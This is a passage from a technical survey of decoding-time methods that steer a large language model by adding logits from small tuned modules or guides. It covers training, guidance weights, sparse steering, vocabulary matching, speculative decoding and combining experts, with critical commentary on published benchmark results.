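| DPO on the guide's own right and wrong solutions | 58.8 |
| DPO on correction pairs only | 57.2 |
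| DPO on preservation pairs only | 51.9 |
| Imitating R1's correct solutions | 60.9 |
| Imitating the guide's own correct solutions | 55.6 |
| Imitating the backbone's correct solutions | 44.7 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that both kinds of pair are necessary. The table supports this, but it also shows that six of the seven ways to retrain the guide made the combination worse than not retraining it. The full method got five more answers right out of 320 than no retraining did, which is too few to establish a benefit on this benchmark.

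Solution length may explain part of the pattern. In every preservation pair, the preferred solution comes from the model that writes briefly, so a guide can reduce its loss just by writing shorter solutions, and may stop checking its work, which is what made it useful. Correction pairs alone always favour the longer style. When the training data includes both kinds, neither style is always preferred. But length can't explain the whole pattern, because training on the guide's own right and wrong solutions, which are all in its long style, also lowered the score.

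The imitation results suggest that a guide's own test score is a poor basis for choosing it. Training the guide on correct solutions, whether the backbone's or its own, made it better at solving problems by itself but made the combination worse. The combination depends on the logit difference between the guide and the untuned model. A guide that learns to write like the backbone may become more accurate while that difference carries less of the long reasoning the backbone lacks.

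On other benchmarks, retraining raised the combination's score on the hardest MATH problems from 55.3 to 58.5 and lowered it on programming problems from 54.1 to 52.4. All the pairs were about mathematics, and Zhang and colleagues infer that each domain needs its own training data. The method suits a developer who has thousands of checkable problems from the target domain and a test large enough to detect a change of two or three points. It is also limited because the guide and the backbone generated their solutions separately, so the guide is never trained on the mistakes that the two make together.

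### Learning a logit difference with one network

A developer can avoid the second small model by training a single network to output the difference directly. Chijiwa and colleagues attach the module to a frozen backbone and compute the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the combined output. The loss at each step is $-\log p(v)$, where $v$ is the next token in the example answer and $p$ is the combined policy. The optimiser updates only the module.

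For each token $u$ in the vocabulary, the update pushes the module's score in proportion to

$$\mathbf{1}[u=v]-p(u)$$

where the first term is 1 for the example's token and 0 for every other. In the earlier example, the combined policy at a guidance weight of 1 gave "So", "Wait" and "Thus" probabilities of 0.359, 0.592 and 0.049. If the example answer continues with "Wait", the push is +0.408 for "Wait", −0.359 for "So" and −0.049 for "Thus". If the combined policy had already given "Wait" 0.99, the push on it would be only 0.01. The module therefore learns mostly where the backbone is wrong or unsure, and learns little of what the backbone can already supply.

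With perfect training, the combined policy would equal the model that ordinary fine-tuning aims for. The module's scores would then be the difference between the tuned and untuned models' logits, which is $\log(p_{\text{tuned}}/p_{\text{untuned}})$ plus a constant. Chijiwa and colleagues prove that every tuned model corresponds to such a set of scores, so training a module instead does not in principle limit what training can achieve. In practice, they start the module as a copy of the backbone. The summed logits are then twice the backbone's, which sharpens the output distribution, so training has to undo this sharpening as well as add the skill.

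One study trained modules on Tulu v2, a large collection of instructions with good responses, using small Llama, Qwen and Falcon models as backbones, and attached them to larger or newer models with the same vocabulary. On grade-school mathematics and instruction-following, the modules performed comparably to a conventional logit difference but required running only one extra model instead of two. In one example, Llama 3 8B answered a problem with just "18", which was wrong. With a module trained on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, it worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 21. The method also worked for image classifiers.

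They also prove that the same module gives similar combined policies on two backbones with similar output distributions. If the KL divergence between the backbones is at most $\varepsilon$, the divergence between the combined policies is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, provided that the module's scores are not too extreme. This result supports reusing the module after a minor model update. It is less useful for a much larger backbone, which is chosen because it behaves differently.

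Chijiwa and colleagues also tried adding a term to the loss that keeps the module's scores closer to uniform. The module became less accurate by itself, but the combination of module and backbone did not get worse and sometimes improved. The best strength for the term varied with the task and the backbone, so they do not yet consider it practical. Like the imitation results for ThinkLogit, this shows that a module's accuracy by itself is a poor measure of how much it improves the backbone.

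Portable Reward Tuning suits a developer who has good example answers and expects to replace the backbone later. Training takes slightly longer than ordinary fine-tuning because the frozen backbone has to run too, but it needs no text generation and is much simpler than reinforcement learning.

### Training a module on verifiable rewards

Example answers may not exist, or may teach a style of reasoning that doesn't suit the pair of models. In UniR, Kim and colleagues instead train the module on the combined policy's own attempts. They use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question.

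1. The combined policy writes eight answers to a question.
2. A program scores each complete answer. In mathematics the score depends on whether the final result is correct, and in translation it measures quality.
3. The software subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The optimiser updates the module to make tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The backbone stays frozen.

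If two of the eight answers to a question are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the module learns nothing from the question. This happens 17% of the time when the combined policy's success rate is one in five, and 85% of the time when it is one in fifty. The module therefore learns mainly from questions that the combined policy already solves sometimes.

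The update for each token has the same form as in Portable Reward Tuning, multiplied by the advantage and the guidance weight. It needs the backbone's probabilities but no gradients through the backbone's layers. GRPO also uses the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the combined policy wrote the answer, to correct for changes to the module since then. For a combined policy, this ratio is

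$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(v\mid s)}{p_{\text{old}}(v\mid s)}=\left(\frac{p_{m,\text{new}}(v\mid s)}{p_{m,\text{old}}(v\mid s)}\right)^{\alpha}\frac{Z_{\text{old}}(s)}{Z_{\text{new}}(s)}$$

The backbone's probability cancels from the ratio because the backbone has not changed. Kim and colleagues simplify further by using only the module's probabilities in the ratio. This drops the last factor, which does not cancel because the normaliser $Z(s)$ depends on the module.

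The omission changes what the module learns. Suppose the combined policy samples "Wait" in the running example, with an advantage of 1. The exact update pushes the logits of "So", "Wait" and "Thus" by −0.359, +0.408 and −0.049. The simplified update uses the module's own probabilities, which are 0.154, 0.691 and 0.154, so it pushes them by −0.154, +0.309 and −0.154. It lowers "So" and "Thus" equally, although the backbone makes "So" the only serious competitor to "Wait". It would also keep raising a token that already has a probability near 1 under the backbone, until the module alone gave it a probability near 1 too. The two updates generally differ after the answers diverge. At the first token of an answer, the difference cancels out if every token has equal weight in the loss, because all eight answers share the same prompt and their advantages sum to zero.

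Code can avoid this problem without extra work. According to the *TRL documentation*, the GRPO loss in Hugging Face's TRL, a widely used library for training language models, computes its ratio from the policy's own probabilities. A program that adds the two sets of logits, applies softmax and passes the result to this loss will use the exact ratio. UniR's scores depend on what its training program computed, so the simplified formula alone does not cast doubt on them.

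### How well UniR works on its training backbone

Kim and colleagues trained their modules on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on a 12,000-problem version of MATH. They attached a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen module to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 backbone, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama module to a 3-billion-parameter Llama backbone. Both backbones improved at mathematics, and the earlier comparison with untrained modules suggests that most of the gain came from training.

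On their conference slides, Kim and colleagues report that UniR scored higher in mathematics and translation than both LoRA and full GRPO, which trains all of the backbone's weights.

Part of that lead may come from sharpening. Random sampling picks fewer poor tokens from a sharper distribution, and the user of a fully trained model could get the same benefit by lowering the temperature. Sharpening by itself does not change which token ranks first, so greedy decoding would be a fairer test of what was learned with each method. UniR also runs 4.5 billion parameters for every token, compared with 3 billion for the fully trained model.

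UniR's practical advantage in training is that it needs less memory. With the Adam optimiser in the usual mixed precision, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes for its weight, gradient and optimiser state, while a frozen one takes two. Leaving aside activations, the intermediate results stored for computing gradients, training all of a 3-billion-parameter model needs about 48 gigabytes, while training a 1.5-billion-parameter module with that model as a frozen backbone needs about 30. The saving grows quickly with the size of the backbone. At 32 billion parameters, training the whole model needs about 512 gigabytes, and training the same module with the model frozen needs about 88.

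LoRA saves even more on these items because it trains so few parameters. But its gradients still have to pass through the whole backbone, so it needs memory for the backbone's activations, and more of it as the batch size grows. Kim and colleagues measured memory use at several batch sizes and attribute UniR's lower use to not passing gradients through the backbone. UniR still spends training time generating text with the large model, because the backbone and the module together generate all eight answers to every question, and running the module adds to that time.

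Kim and colleagues also found that rewards rose more steadily than in ordinary GRPO, which they attribute to the frozen backbone. This is plausible because the backbone's logits remain in the sum, so a bad update can't easily ruin the text.

Larger modules gained more from training. Starting from a model that could already reason also helped. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved the backbone's mathematics scores with no further training, and improved them more after UniR training. A developer with access to such a model should probably start with it and check how much UniR training adds.

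Kim and colleagues also examined what the module had learned. The sum of its log-probabilities was higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and training widened the gap. They conclude that the module has learned the reward. The evidence is consistent with this, but answer length could explain part of the gap, because the sum falls as an answer gets longer and wrong answers are often longer. Comparing correct and wrong answers of equal length would be a better test.

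UniR suits tasks where a program can score answers and the backbone sometimes succeeds. If the developer can train the backbone, full GRPO produces a model that is simpler to run. Whether the module is still worth training then depends on how much of its accuracy lead comes from more than sharpening, and on whether the developer can reuse it with other backbones.

### Training a module on preferences

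No program can reliably check whether an answer is polite or harmless. For such qualities, Xu and colleagues train a module on pairs in which a judge has marked one answer as better. They call it an autoregressive reward model because, like a language model, it gives every possible next token a log-probability, which serves as that token's reward. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta_r\sum_t\log p_m(y^+_t\mid s^+_t)-\beta_r\sum_t\log p_m(y^-_t\mid s^-_t)\Big)$$

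where $y^+$ is the preferred answer, $y^-$ is the rejected one, and $s^+_t$ and $s^-_t$ are the prompt and the text before token $t$ in each answer. The judge compares only complete answers, but each answer's total is a sum over tokens, so training has to distribute the preference among them. After training on harmlessness data, the module gave relatively high rewards to "respect" and "kind" in one answer and low rewards to "ignore" and "cruel" in another.

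The constant $\beta_r$ controls how large the module's scores become. The module reaches 90% confidence in the judge's choice when the preferred answer's total log-probability exceeds the rejected one's by $2.2/\beta_r$. This gap is 4.4 when $\beta_r$ is 0.5, 44 when it is 0.05 and 220 when it is 0.01, so a developer who changes $\beta_r$ will probably need a new guidance weight too. Xu and colleagues used all three values, depending on the data, with 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness in one experiment.

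The formula is the DPO loss without the reference model. DPO ties the result to the model that serves as the reference, whereas a GenARM module can be trained once, with no backbone in memory, and attached to any model that has the same vocabulary. However, without the reference, the two answers in a pair may not start with equal probabilities of being preferred. Suppose the module initially gives each token a probability of one half, and the judge prefers a 200-token answer to a 100-token one. With $\beta_r$ at 0.05, the module starts with a 97% probability that the shorter answer is preferred, compared with 50% under DPO. Training has to overcome this bias before the module can learn anything about quality.

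Training the module takes little longer than training an ordinary reward model, which gives one score to a complete answer. With 7-billion-parameter models and the same data, GenARM's module took 12,162 seconds to train and the ordinary reward model took 11,722, a difference of 4%. The module's advantage comes during generation, because an ordinary reward model is not trained to score partial answers. Xu and colleagues compared the two on a 7-billion-parameter backbone, with GPT-4 judging the answers to 300 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. GenARM won 65% of comparisons and lost 26% against ARGS, which applies an ordinary reward model to partial answers.

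GenARM won 48% of comparisons against the same backbone tuned directly with DPO and lost 45%. The three-point gap is well within sampling error for 300 prompts, so the result is best read as a tie. This is still a good result for a module whose preference training didn't involve the backbone, but it is an easy case because the module and the backbone started from the same 7-billion-parameter model.

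Xu and colleagues also interpret the module's scores. If people choose between answers by how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour, then a module that minimises the loss recovers an advantage function, which measures how much better a token is than the average choice at that point, counting later consequences. That would be close to what a logit module needs. But this interpretation assumes people judge answers that way, and the advantage function is based on the best continuation under the learned preferences rather than on what a particular backbone will write.

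The same loss could be applied to pairs of correct and incorrect solutions, such as those Zhang and colleagues collected. Xu and colleagues tested only human-preference tasks and left mathematics and programming to future work. For those subjects, UniR has the advantage of training on text generated by the combined policy, so the module can learn from mistakes that appear only when the two models are used together.

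## Running the combination: strength, timing, tokenizers and speed

Once a developer has a module or a pair of small models, the main setting to choose is the guidance weight. Most published results use a weight of 1. Ouyang and colleagues used it in their main experiments with RAST and found that weights from 0.3 to 1.5 were workable. Zhang and colleagues tried five weights between 0.5 and 1.5 for ThinkLogit on the 40 problems in AMC23. A weight of 1 scored highest, and they kept it for every other benchmark and pair of models. The test shows that 1 is a sensible default, but it can't reliably separate 1 from 0.75 or 1.25, because with 320 answers per weight, chance alone could move each score by about two points.

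Changing the weight on a logit difference has the same effect as changing the KL penalty $\beta$. The difference is the guide's implicit reward divided by $\beta$, so a weight of 2 is equivalent to halving $\beta$. A UniR module is trained with the weight applied. Kim and colleagues used a weight of 1 in both training and testing, so the module's scores are already scaled for that weight.

A new backbone may need a different weight. In the running example, the module puts "Wait" ahead of "So" at any weight above two-thirds. If a more confident backbone scored "So" three logits above "Wait" instead of one, the same module would need a weight above 2.

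### Signs of a bad weight, and how one token spoils an answer

If the weight is too low, the answers look like the backbone's own. With a reasoning guide, this means short solutions with little checking. If the weight is too high, the text may contain odd words, repeat itself or reach the length limit.

Zhang and colleagues describe three failures at their usual weight of 1. In one, a geometry problem, the steered model set up the equations correctly but missed the idea it needed to finish. It rederived the same condition in different words for over 1,000 tokens, then guessed. In another, a digit puzzle, it made a wrong assumption, reached the contradiction 18 = 9, and rechecked the example in the question for the rest of its output.

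The third problem was a game in which players remove one or four counters from a stack. The model worked out that a stack of 21 is a winning position, then listed 21 among the losing ones. This error hid the pattern in the losing positions, which leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5. The model went back to checking stacks one by one and could not reach 2,024 within the length limit.

Zhang and colleagues blame the looping in the first case on guidance that kept the model from stopping, and suggest lowering the weight when text starts to repeat. They did not test this. Running the same problems at several weights would show whether the weight causes the looping or the backbone can't solve the problems.

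One bad token can do this much damage because it stays in the text that both the backbone and the module use for every later prediction. Even rare errors become likely over a long answer. In an earlier example, a weight of 1 raised an absurd token's probability from three in a billion to one in ten thousand. If every step carried that risk, an answer of 8,192 tokens, the limit in the ThinkLogit tests, would contain at least one absurd token 56% of the time. A reasoning model can sometimes recover, since "Wait" often begins a correction, but it did not in the counter game.

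A developer who tunes the weight should therefore record the average answer length, the share of answers that hit the limit and the share with repeated passages, as well as accuracy. These measurements help show whether a low score comes from too little steering or too much. The problems used for tuning should be separate from those in the final test.

### Steering only some tokens

Steering the backbone only where it needs help should prevent some of these errors. Ouyang and colleagues found that an untuned model's top choice usually matches the tuned model's, so most steps probably need no steering. The difficulty is knowing which ones do. To decide, one method from 2026 uses the backbone's uncertainty and another uses the guide's confidence.

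*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steers only where the backbone is uncertain, as measured by entropy, $-\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$, which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. When the entropy exceeds a threshold, a trained value model scores the backbone's top candidates, and the software multiplies each candidate's probability by *e* to the power of its weighted score. Otherwise the backbone's distribution is left unchanged. The value model gives each candidate a single score instead of producing logits for the whole vocabulary, but these scores change the probabilities in the same way as added logits would.

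With small Qwen and Llama backbones, this rule worked better than steering random tokens, steering only the start of the answer, or choosing tokens by attention patterns. In larger tests of harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty, scores usually peaked when the method steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. Steering about 20% was usually as good as generating eight answers and keeping the best, while using about a quarter of the compute. Raising the strength made two Qwen models worse at following instructions when every token was steered, but improved the results when fewer were.

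Hu and colleagues also used value models of 3 and 4 billion parameters to steer backbones of 8 and 14 billion, and the best share of tokens to steer was often even lower. The judge model came from the same Skywork series as the reward model used in training, so the scores may be somewhat generous. But the comparison between dense and sparse steering gave similar results when GPT-4o was the judge.

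The best entropy threshold was about 1 for most models and tasks, but this may be too high for reasoning. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of only 0.69, and the backbone's entropy at the step in the running example is 0.83. A threshold of 1 would leave both cases unsteered, even though a reasoning module is useful because it can promote "Wait". At any threshold, the rule also misses steps where the backbone is confident but wrong.

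Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Your Guide Only When Certain*, instead use the guide's confidence to decide when it should intervene. Their guide is a 4-million-parameter agent that accepts or rejects each token the backbone proposes. On most tokens, it gave the two options nearly equal probabilities. Their method, TUSA, measures confidence as log 2 minus the entropy of the agent's decision, which is 0.37 when the agent gives one option a 90% probability and only 0.005 at 55%. It multiplies this confidence by a score for how rare the proposed token is in ordinary text, and lets the agent intervene only if the product is high compared with recent tokens.

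TUSA steered about 45% of tokens on a general benchmark and 60% on a safety benchmark. Across five backbones of 3 to 8 billion parameters, its answers won more comparisons than they lost against steering every token, by an average of about 5 percentage points on two general benchmarks. On three safety benchmarks it beat steering random tokens by 6 to 12 points, so which tokens are steered matters as well as how many.

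However, steering fewer tokens lost some of the agent's safety benefit. Zhu and colleagues compared TUSA with dense steering nine times on the three Mistral backbones, and TUSA's answers were more helpful in all nine but less harmless in eight. The rarity score would probably also work badly for reasoning. It suits safety because the important tokens there are rare words like "trafficking", while those in reasoning include common words like "wait", "but" and "instead".

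Steering can also vary in strength instead of switching on and off. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the maximum strength by one minus the gap between the two highest token probabilities. In the running example the gap is 0.42, so the strength would be 58% of the maximum. The method has no separate module, because it contrasts early and late passes through a single model that reuses its layers. The larger reasoning model in the paper gained an average of 7.3 points on three mathematics benchmarks with variable strength and 6.7 with fixed strength, so most of the gain came from steering at all, and varying the strength added only 0.6 points.

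Skipping a given percentage of tokens saves a smaller percentage of the time, because before a module can score a later token, it has to read everything written since it last ran. It can read those tokens in a single pass, which is much faster than running at each one, but only if the rule for skipping does not depend on the module. A rule based on the backbone's entropy meets this condition and takes almost no extra computation, since the backbone runs anyway. TUSA's rule depends on the agent's confidence, and TUSA took about as long as dense steering.

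### Searching over chunks of text

*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the logit difference to choose between pieces of text that the backbone has already written, instead of adding it at each token. The backbone's token probabilities stay unchanged.

1. The software keeps $W$ partial answers. The backbone extends each of them in $K$ different ways by a chunk of $L$ tokens.
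2. A small tuned model and its untuned version read each extended answer. Its score is the tuned model's log-probability for the whole text so far minus the untuned model's.
3. The software keeps the $W$ highest-scoring answers and repeats until they are complete, then returns the best one.

When $W$ and $K$ are both 2, the backbone generates four chunks per round and the software discards two. If $W$ is 1 and the chunk is as long as the answer, the method reduces to generating $K$ answers and keeping the best.

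Scoring an unfinished answer makes sense because, in theory, the log-probability difference measures how much the text so far has raised the small model's soft value above its value at the prompt. The difference therefore includes a forecast of the rest of the answer, but that forecast is based on how the small model would continue, so it has the same weakness as a logit difference added to a larger backbone.

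Zhou and colleagues guided stronger models with pairs of existing 7-billion-parameter models that, on their own, won only about 10% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo. This raised Llama-3-70B-Instruct's win rate from 34.4% to 37.9% and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's from 16.0% to 20.1%. The search needs only text from the backbone, so it worked on GPT-3.5 without access to its logits.

The main drawback is that the backbone writes $W \times K$ times as much text. The search can also choose only from continuations the backbone samples. If the backbone starts to recheck its work 1% of the time, four samples will include a recheck only about 4% of the time, whereas adding logits can immediately make it the most likely continuation. The search is therefore better suited to preferences, where the backbone already produces good and bad versions, than to eliciting a new style of reasoning. Searching harder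 also risks over-optimisation, in which answers score well with the small models but drift away from the backbone's normal text. Hu and colleagues ran the same kind of search with their value model and got equal results by steering 20% to 40% of tokens, using a quarter to half of the compute.

### Matching different vocabularies

The search works across vocabularies because the small models can use their own tokenizers. A developer who adds logits from a different model family has to convert them first, and published results range from a large loss to large gains.

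| Method | Module or guide | Backbone | How the vocabularies are matched | Signal added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniR | Llama, 1B | Qwen, 3B | Map between embeddings | Full log-probabilities | Average on five mathematics benchmarks falls from 35.6 to 18.3 |
| ThinkLogit | Qwen, 1.5B | EXAONE, 32B | Map by similar spelling | Logit difference | MATH-500 score rises by 25.9 points |
| Byte-level proxy-tuning | OLMo, 1B | Llama, 8B | Conversion to bytes | Logit difference | GSM8K score rises from 55.3 to 76.6 |

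Kim and colleagues matched the vocabularies with EVA, which fits a linear map between two models' token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in each model. Adding an untrained Llama module lowered the Qwen backbone's average from 35.6 to 12.7. UniR training raised it to 18.3, still far below the backbone alone. Kim and colleagues conclude that the learned reasoning does transfer and that the map caused the loss. It is uncertain whether the reasoning transferred, since training may simply have made the module less disruptive. Their explanation for the loss is more convincing, because an untrained Qwen module, which needed no map, left the same backbone's average at 36.1.

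Zhang and colleagues used a simpler map that pairs each token with the one that takes the fewest character edits to reach. The software builds this map once, before generating any text. Their Qwen guide improved the MATH-500 scores of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and of 32-billion-parameter OLMo and EXAONE models, with the largest gain on EXAONE.

The two experiments differ in the guide, the backbone, the map and the benchmark, so comparing them can't show why one failed and the other succeeded. One plausible explanation, which neither group tested, is that a bad map does less harm to logit differences than to full log-probabilities. Suppose the backbone and the module both give token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, but the map swaps the two tokens. Adding full log-probabilities multiplies 0.9 by 0.1 for both tokens, which makes them equally likely. With a logit difference,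 the tuned and untuned small models usually give each token the same score, so the difference is zero for both tokens and the swap does no harm.

The map's errors would then matter only where tuning had changed something, although at those steps the difference could raise the wrong token's logit. A fairly direct test would subtract the untrained Llama module's logits from the trained module's, using the same map, and add the result to the Qwen backbone's logits. Until someone runs this test, a developer can check whether a map works for full log-probabilities by adding an untrained module. If the score drops sharply, as it did with EVA, training is unlikely to fix the combination.

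Hayase and colleagues avoid mapping tokens by converting every model's predictions into predictions of the next byte. Any text is a sequence of bytes, each with one of 256 values, so all models can share this vocabulary. Each byte's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all continuations that start with it. In the running example, "S" gets 0.665, "W" gets 0.245 and "T" gets 0.090. If the vocabulary also contained "We", its probability would count towards "W" too.

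The conversion is harder in the middle of a word. After the bytes "hypot", the model might be writing "hypothesis" or "hypotenuse", and different tokens could cover the same letters. The software therefore keeps a tree of all the valid token sequences that fit the text and adds up their probabilities for each possible next byte. The tree stays small because token boundaries are uncertain only in the last few bytes. The software then adds and subtracts the models' log-probabilities for each byte, as it would for tokens.

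Hayase and colleagues tested proxy-tuning by adding the difference between OLMo2-1B-Instruct and OLMo2-1B to an untuned Llama-3.1-8B. The combination scored 76.6 on GSM8K, far above the backbone's 55.3 and the guide's 51.9. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 59.5, compared with 27.8 for the backbone and 35.2 for the guide. MMLU has four options per question, so the backbone was barely above guessing, and much of the combination's gain over it probably came from following the instructions and answer format. On AlpacaEval 2, which tests instruction-following, the combination only tied with the guide at 33.5.

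Byte-level sampling is slow because English text in their experiments averaged about 4.5 characters per token, so generating it byte by byte takes four or five times as many steps. Normalising at every byte also gives a slightly different combined policy from normalising at every token, for the same reason that products over tokens and over whole answers differ. Byte conversion is therefore most useful for testing whether a guide from another model family helps at all. If speed matters, a spelling map is worth trying.

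### Speed and speculative decoding

Kim and colleagues timed a Llama backbone on grade-school mathematics. The backbone took 0.0262 seconds per token on its own and 0.0414 with a UniR module, an increase of 58%. Speculative decoding cut the combined time to 0.0279 seconds, about 6% slower than the backbone alone.

Speculative decoding saves time because a large model can score several tokens in one pass almost as quickly as one. When it writes a token at a time, it spends most of each step loading its weights from memory. In the basic version, applied to a logit module, the steps are:

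1. The module drafts several tokens by itself, and the software saves its logits.
2. The backbone reads the whole draft in one pass and outputs logits for every position.
3. The software adds the two sets of logits to get the combined policy at each position, then checks the draft from left to right. If the combined policy gives a token probability $p$ and the module gave it $q$, the software keeps the token with probability $p/q$, or always if $p$ is larger.
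4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement token, with probabilities proportional to $p-q$ wherever this is positive.

In the running example, the module gives "So", "Wait" and "Thus" probabilities of 0.154, 0.691 and 0.154, and the combined policy gives them 0.359, 0.592 and 0.049. The software always keeps a drafted "So", keeps "Wait" 86% of the time and keeps "Thus" 32% of the time. It replaces every rejected token with "So", the only token more likely under the combined policy than under the module. The final probabilities exactly match the combined policy's, so the method changes the speed without affecting quality.

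The module's draft survives about 80% of the time at this step. If this held at every step, a draft of four tokens would produce about 3.4 tokens for each pass of the backbone, including the token the software adds after the last accepted one. If the module and the combined policy often disagree, the software throws away most drafts and the gain shrinks, so the acceptance rate is worth monitoring.

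Kim and colleagues used a version of speculative decoding called collaborative decoding via speculation, which in theory is never slower than ordinary logit addition. Their comparison slightly favors UniR, because speculative decoding could also speed up the backbone alone. They report that UniR raises the compute per token from 6.17 to 7.16 billion operations with Qwen models. At the usual two operations per parameter, the extra 0.99 billion is consistent with their half-billion-parameter module. The 1.5-billion-parameter module used for their main results should add about 3 billion, or roughly half of the backbone's compute.

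A small module adds less relative overhead when the backbone is larger. ThinkLogit runs two small models alongside its 32-billion-parameter backbone, yet generation slowed by only about a quarter, even though the software ran the three models one after another. Zhang and colleagues expect that running them simultaneously on separate GPUs would remove most of the delay, but they did not measure this.

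Longer answers can add more time than running the extra models. If a reasoning guide makes the backbone write five times as much, the answer takes five times as long even without any slowdown per token, and 6.6 times as long at ThinkLogit's speed. This added time comes from the reasoning style rather than logit addition, since a model fully tuned for long reasoning also writes long answers. A developer comparing the combination with the untuned backbone should still account for it, for example by giving the backbone the same total time to generate several answers.

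### Access to commercial models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use all of these methods. Commercial interfaces are more limited. For example, the interfaces to the older OpenAI models used in the DExperts and proxy-tuning experiments returned log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens.

Zhang and colleagues point to another option, OpenAI's `logit_bias` setting, which lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. In principle, a user could steer the backbone this way without seeing its logits. The user would run the small models locally, send the difference between those models' logits as the bias, receive one token and repeat. This requires a separate request for every token, a guide with the same vocabulary as the commercial model, and an interface that can continue a partial answer. If the provider limits the number of biased tokens, the user can send only the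 largest differences. An entropy rule or UniR training would still need the backbone's probabilities.

Providers change these features often and may offer them for only some models, so a developer choosing a method needs to know how many log-probabilities the interface returns, whether it accepts token biases for the chosen model, and whether it can continue unfinished text. If it can only continue unfinished text, weak-to-strong search is the remaining option.

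## Adding several modules at once

A developer who has one module for mathematics and another for translation can attach both to the same backbone by adding up their outputs. For $k$ modules that output full log-probabilities, as UniR's do, the combined policy is

$$p(v\mid s)\propto p_b(v\mid s)\prod_{i=1}^{k}p_i(v\mid s)^{\alpha_i}$$

where $p_i$ is the distribution of module $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its guidance weight. In logits, this is the backbone's score plus a weighted sum of the modules' log-probabilities. For logit differences, each $p_i$ becomes the ratio of the tuned to the untuned small model's probability. Guides that come from the same small model can share one untuned copy, so two skills need three small models rather than four.

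Adding full log-probabilities sharpens the distribution further with each module. In the earlier example, a module that added no information turned a split of 0.7 to 0.3 into 0.84 to 0.16, and adding a second identical module at full weight would give 0.93 to 0.07. Using weights that sum to one avoids this extra sharpening, and adding logit differences instead doesn't cause any.

Kim and colleagues present the weighted sum of modules as the exact solution for a weighted sum of rewards. The earlier example of two conflicting rewards shows that this is not true in general, so it is important to know when the sum works.

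### When adding experts provably works

Kumar and colleagues give conditions under which it works exactly. Their specialists, which they call experts, share a base model $p_b$, and they combine them as

$$\hat p(v\mid s)=\frac{1}{Z(s)}\,p_b(v\mid s)\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p_i(v\mid s)}{p_b(v\mid s)}$$

In the simplest version of the theorem, the positions in the answer divide into separate blocks, one for each expert and one for the base. An expert may differ from the base only inside its own block, and its output there must be statistically independent of the rest of the answer. Under the base model, the blocks must also be independent of one another. The combination then generates each expert's block with the same distribution as that expert, and the remaining block with the same distribution as the base. Kumar and colleagues call this a projective composition, because looking at one block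 alone is a projection onto that block.

At any position, at most one expert differs from the base, so every other ratio equals one. Multiplying the remaining ratio by $p_b$ gives that expert's own probabilities, which sum to one. The normaliser $Z(s)$ is therefore one at every step, so the token-by-token product equals the whole-answer product.

To check the theorem, Kumar and colleagues trained three tiny transformers on strings of 16 characters. The base copies its input, one expert replaces every A with K, and the other replaces every M with B. When the input character is A, the second expert makes the same prediction as the base, so its ratio cancels and the combination outputs the first expert's K. The combination made both replacements correctly in every unseen string they tried.

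This confirms the algebra in an easy case, where each position has one right character and the experts never conflict. They would conflict if both replaced A, one with K and the other with B. If each of the three models gave its own choice a probability of 0.98 and each of the two alternatives 0.01, the combination would write K half the time and B half the time.

Fixed blocks don't suit reasoning, where the right moment to use a skill depends on the work so far. Kumar and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem. In their example, the base model can do algebra, one expert can also apply the identity $\sin^2 x+\cos^2 x=1$, and the other can also apply $\sec^2 x-\tan^2 x=1$. The theorem assumes that each expert differs from the base only within one stretch of the answer, that the text so far determines where that stretch begins and ends, and that no two stretches overlap. The same proof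 as before shows that the combination follows each expert on its own stretch and the base everywhere else.

These conditions are hard to meet. The text so far must never leave a choice between the two identities, although many real proofs could use either. On a problem that needs both, each expert must also behave exactly like the base outside its own part, even after the other expert has changed the text. Ordinary tuning does nothing to ensure this, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain why trained models would meet the conditions even approximately. The theorem guarantees only that the combination follows the right expert, not that the expert is correct.

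A third theorem extends the result to experts that change different features of an answer rather than different tokens, such as two aspects of writing style. Its proof has a gap because it treats the combination as a whole-answer product and drops the normalisers, even though they no longer have to equal one.

For example, suppose the base writes two tokens, picking A or B at random, then C or D at random. One expert makes the second token C 90% of the time. The other writes either AC or BD 90% of the time. The experts change two independent features, so by the theorem, the combination should have each feature 90% of the time. A whole-answer product would, but token-by-token addition produces each feature only 74% of the time. It starts with A and B equally often, and after B, one expert favors C as strongly as the other favors D, so they cancel out.

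### A maths expert and a coding expert

Kumar and colleagues also combined two public experts that other researchers had fine-tuned from Gemma 2 2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model. They evaluated the combination on GSM8K, MATH, and two tests of writing short programs, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, using greedy decoding and up to 512 new tokens per answer.

| Benchmark | Base | Maths expert | Coding expert | Combination |
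|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.2 | 50.2 | 3.2 | 41.2 |
| MATH | 16.3 | 25.5 | 16.7 | 24.2 |
| HumanEval+ | 3.7 | 13.4 | 24.4 | 30.5 |
| MBPP+ | 33.9 | 32.8 | 38.1 | 39.4 |

The combination kept about four-fifths of the maths expert's gain on GSM8K and slightly more on MATH. It also beat the coding expert on both programming benchmarks, but these gains are less certain. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so the lead there is ten programs.

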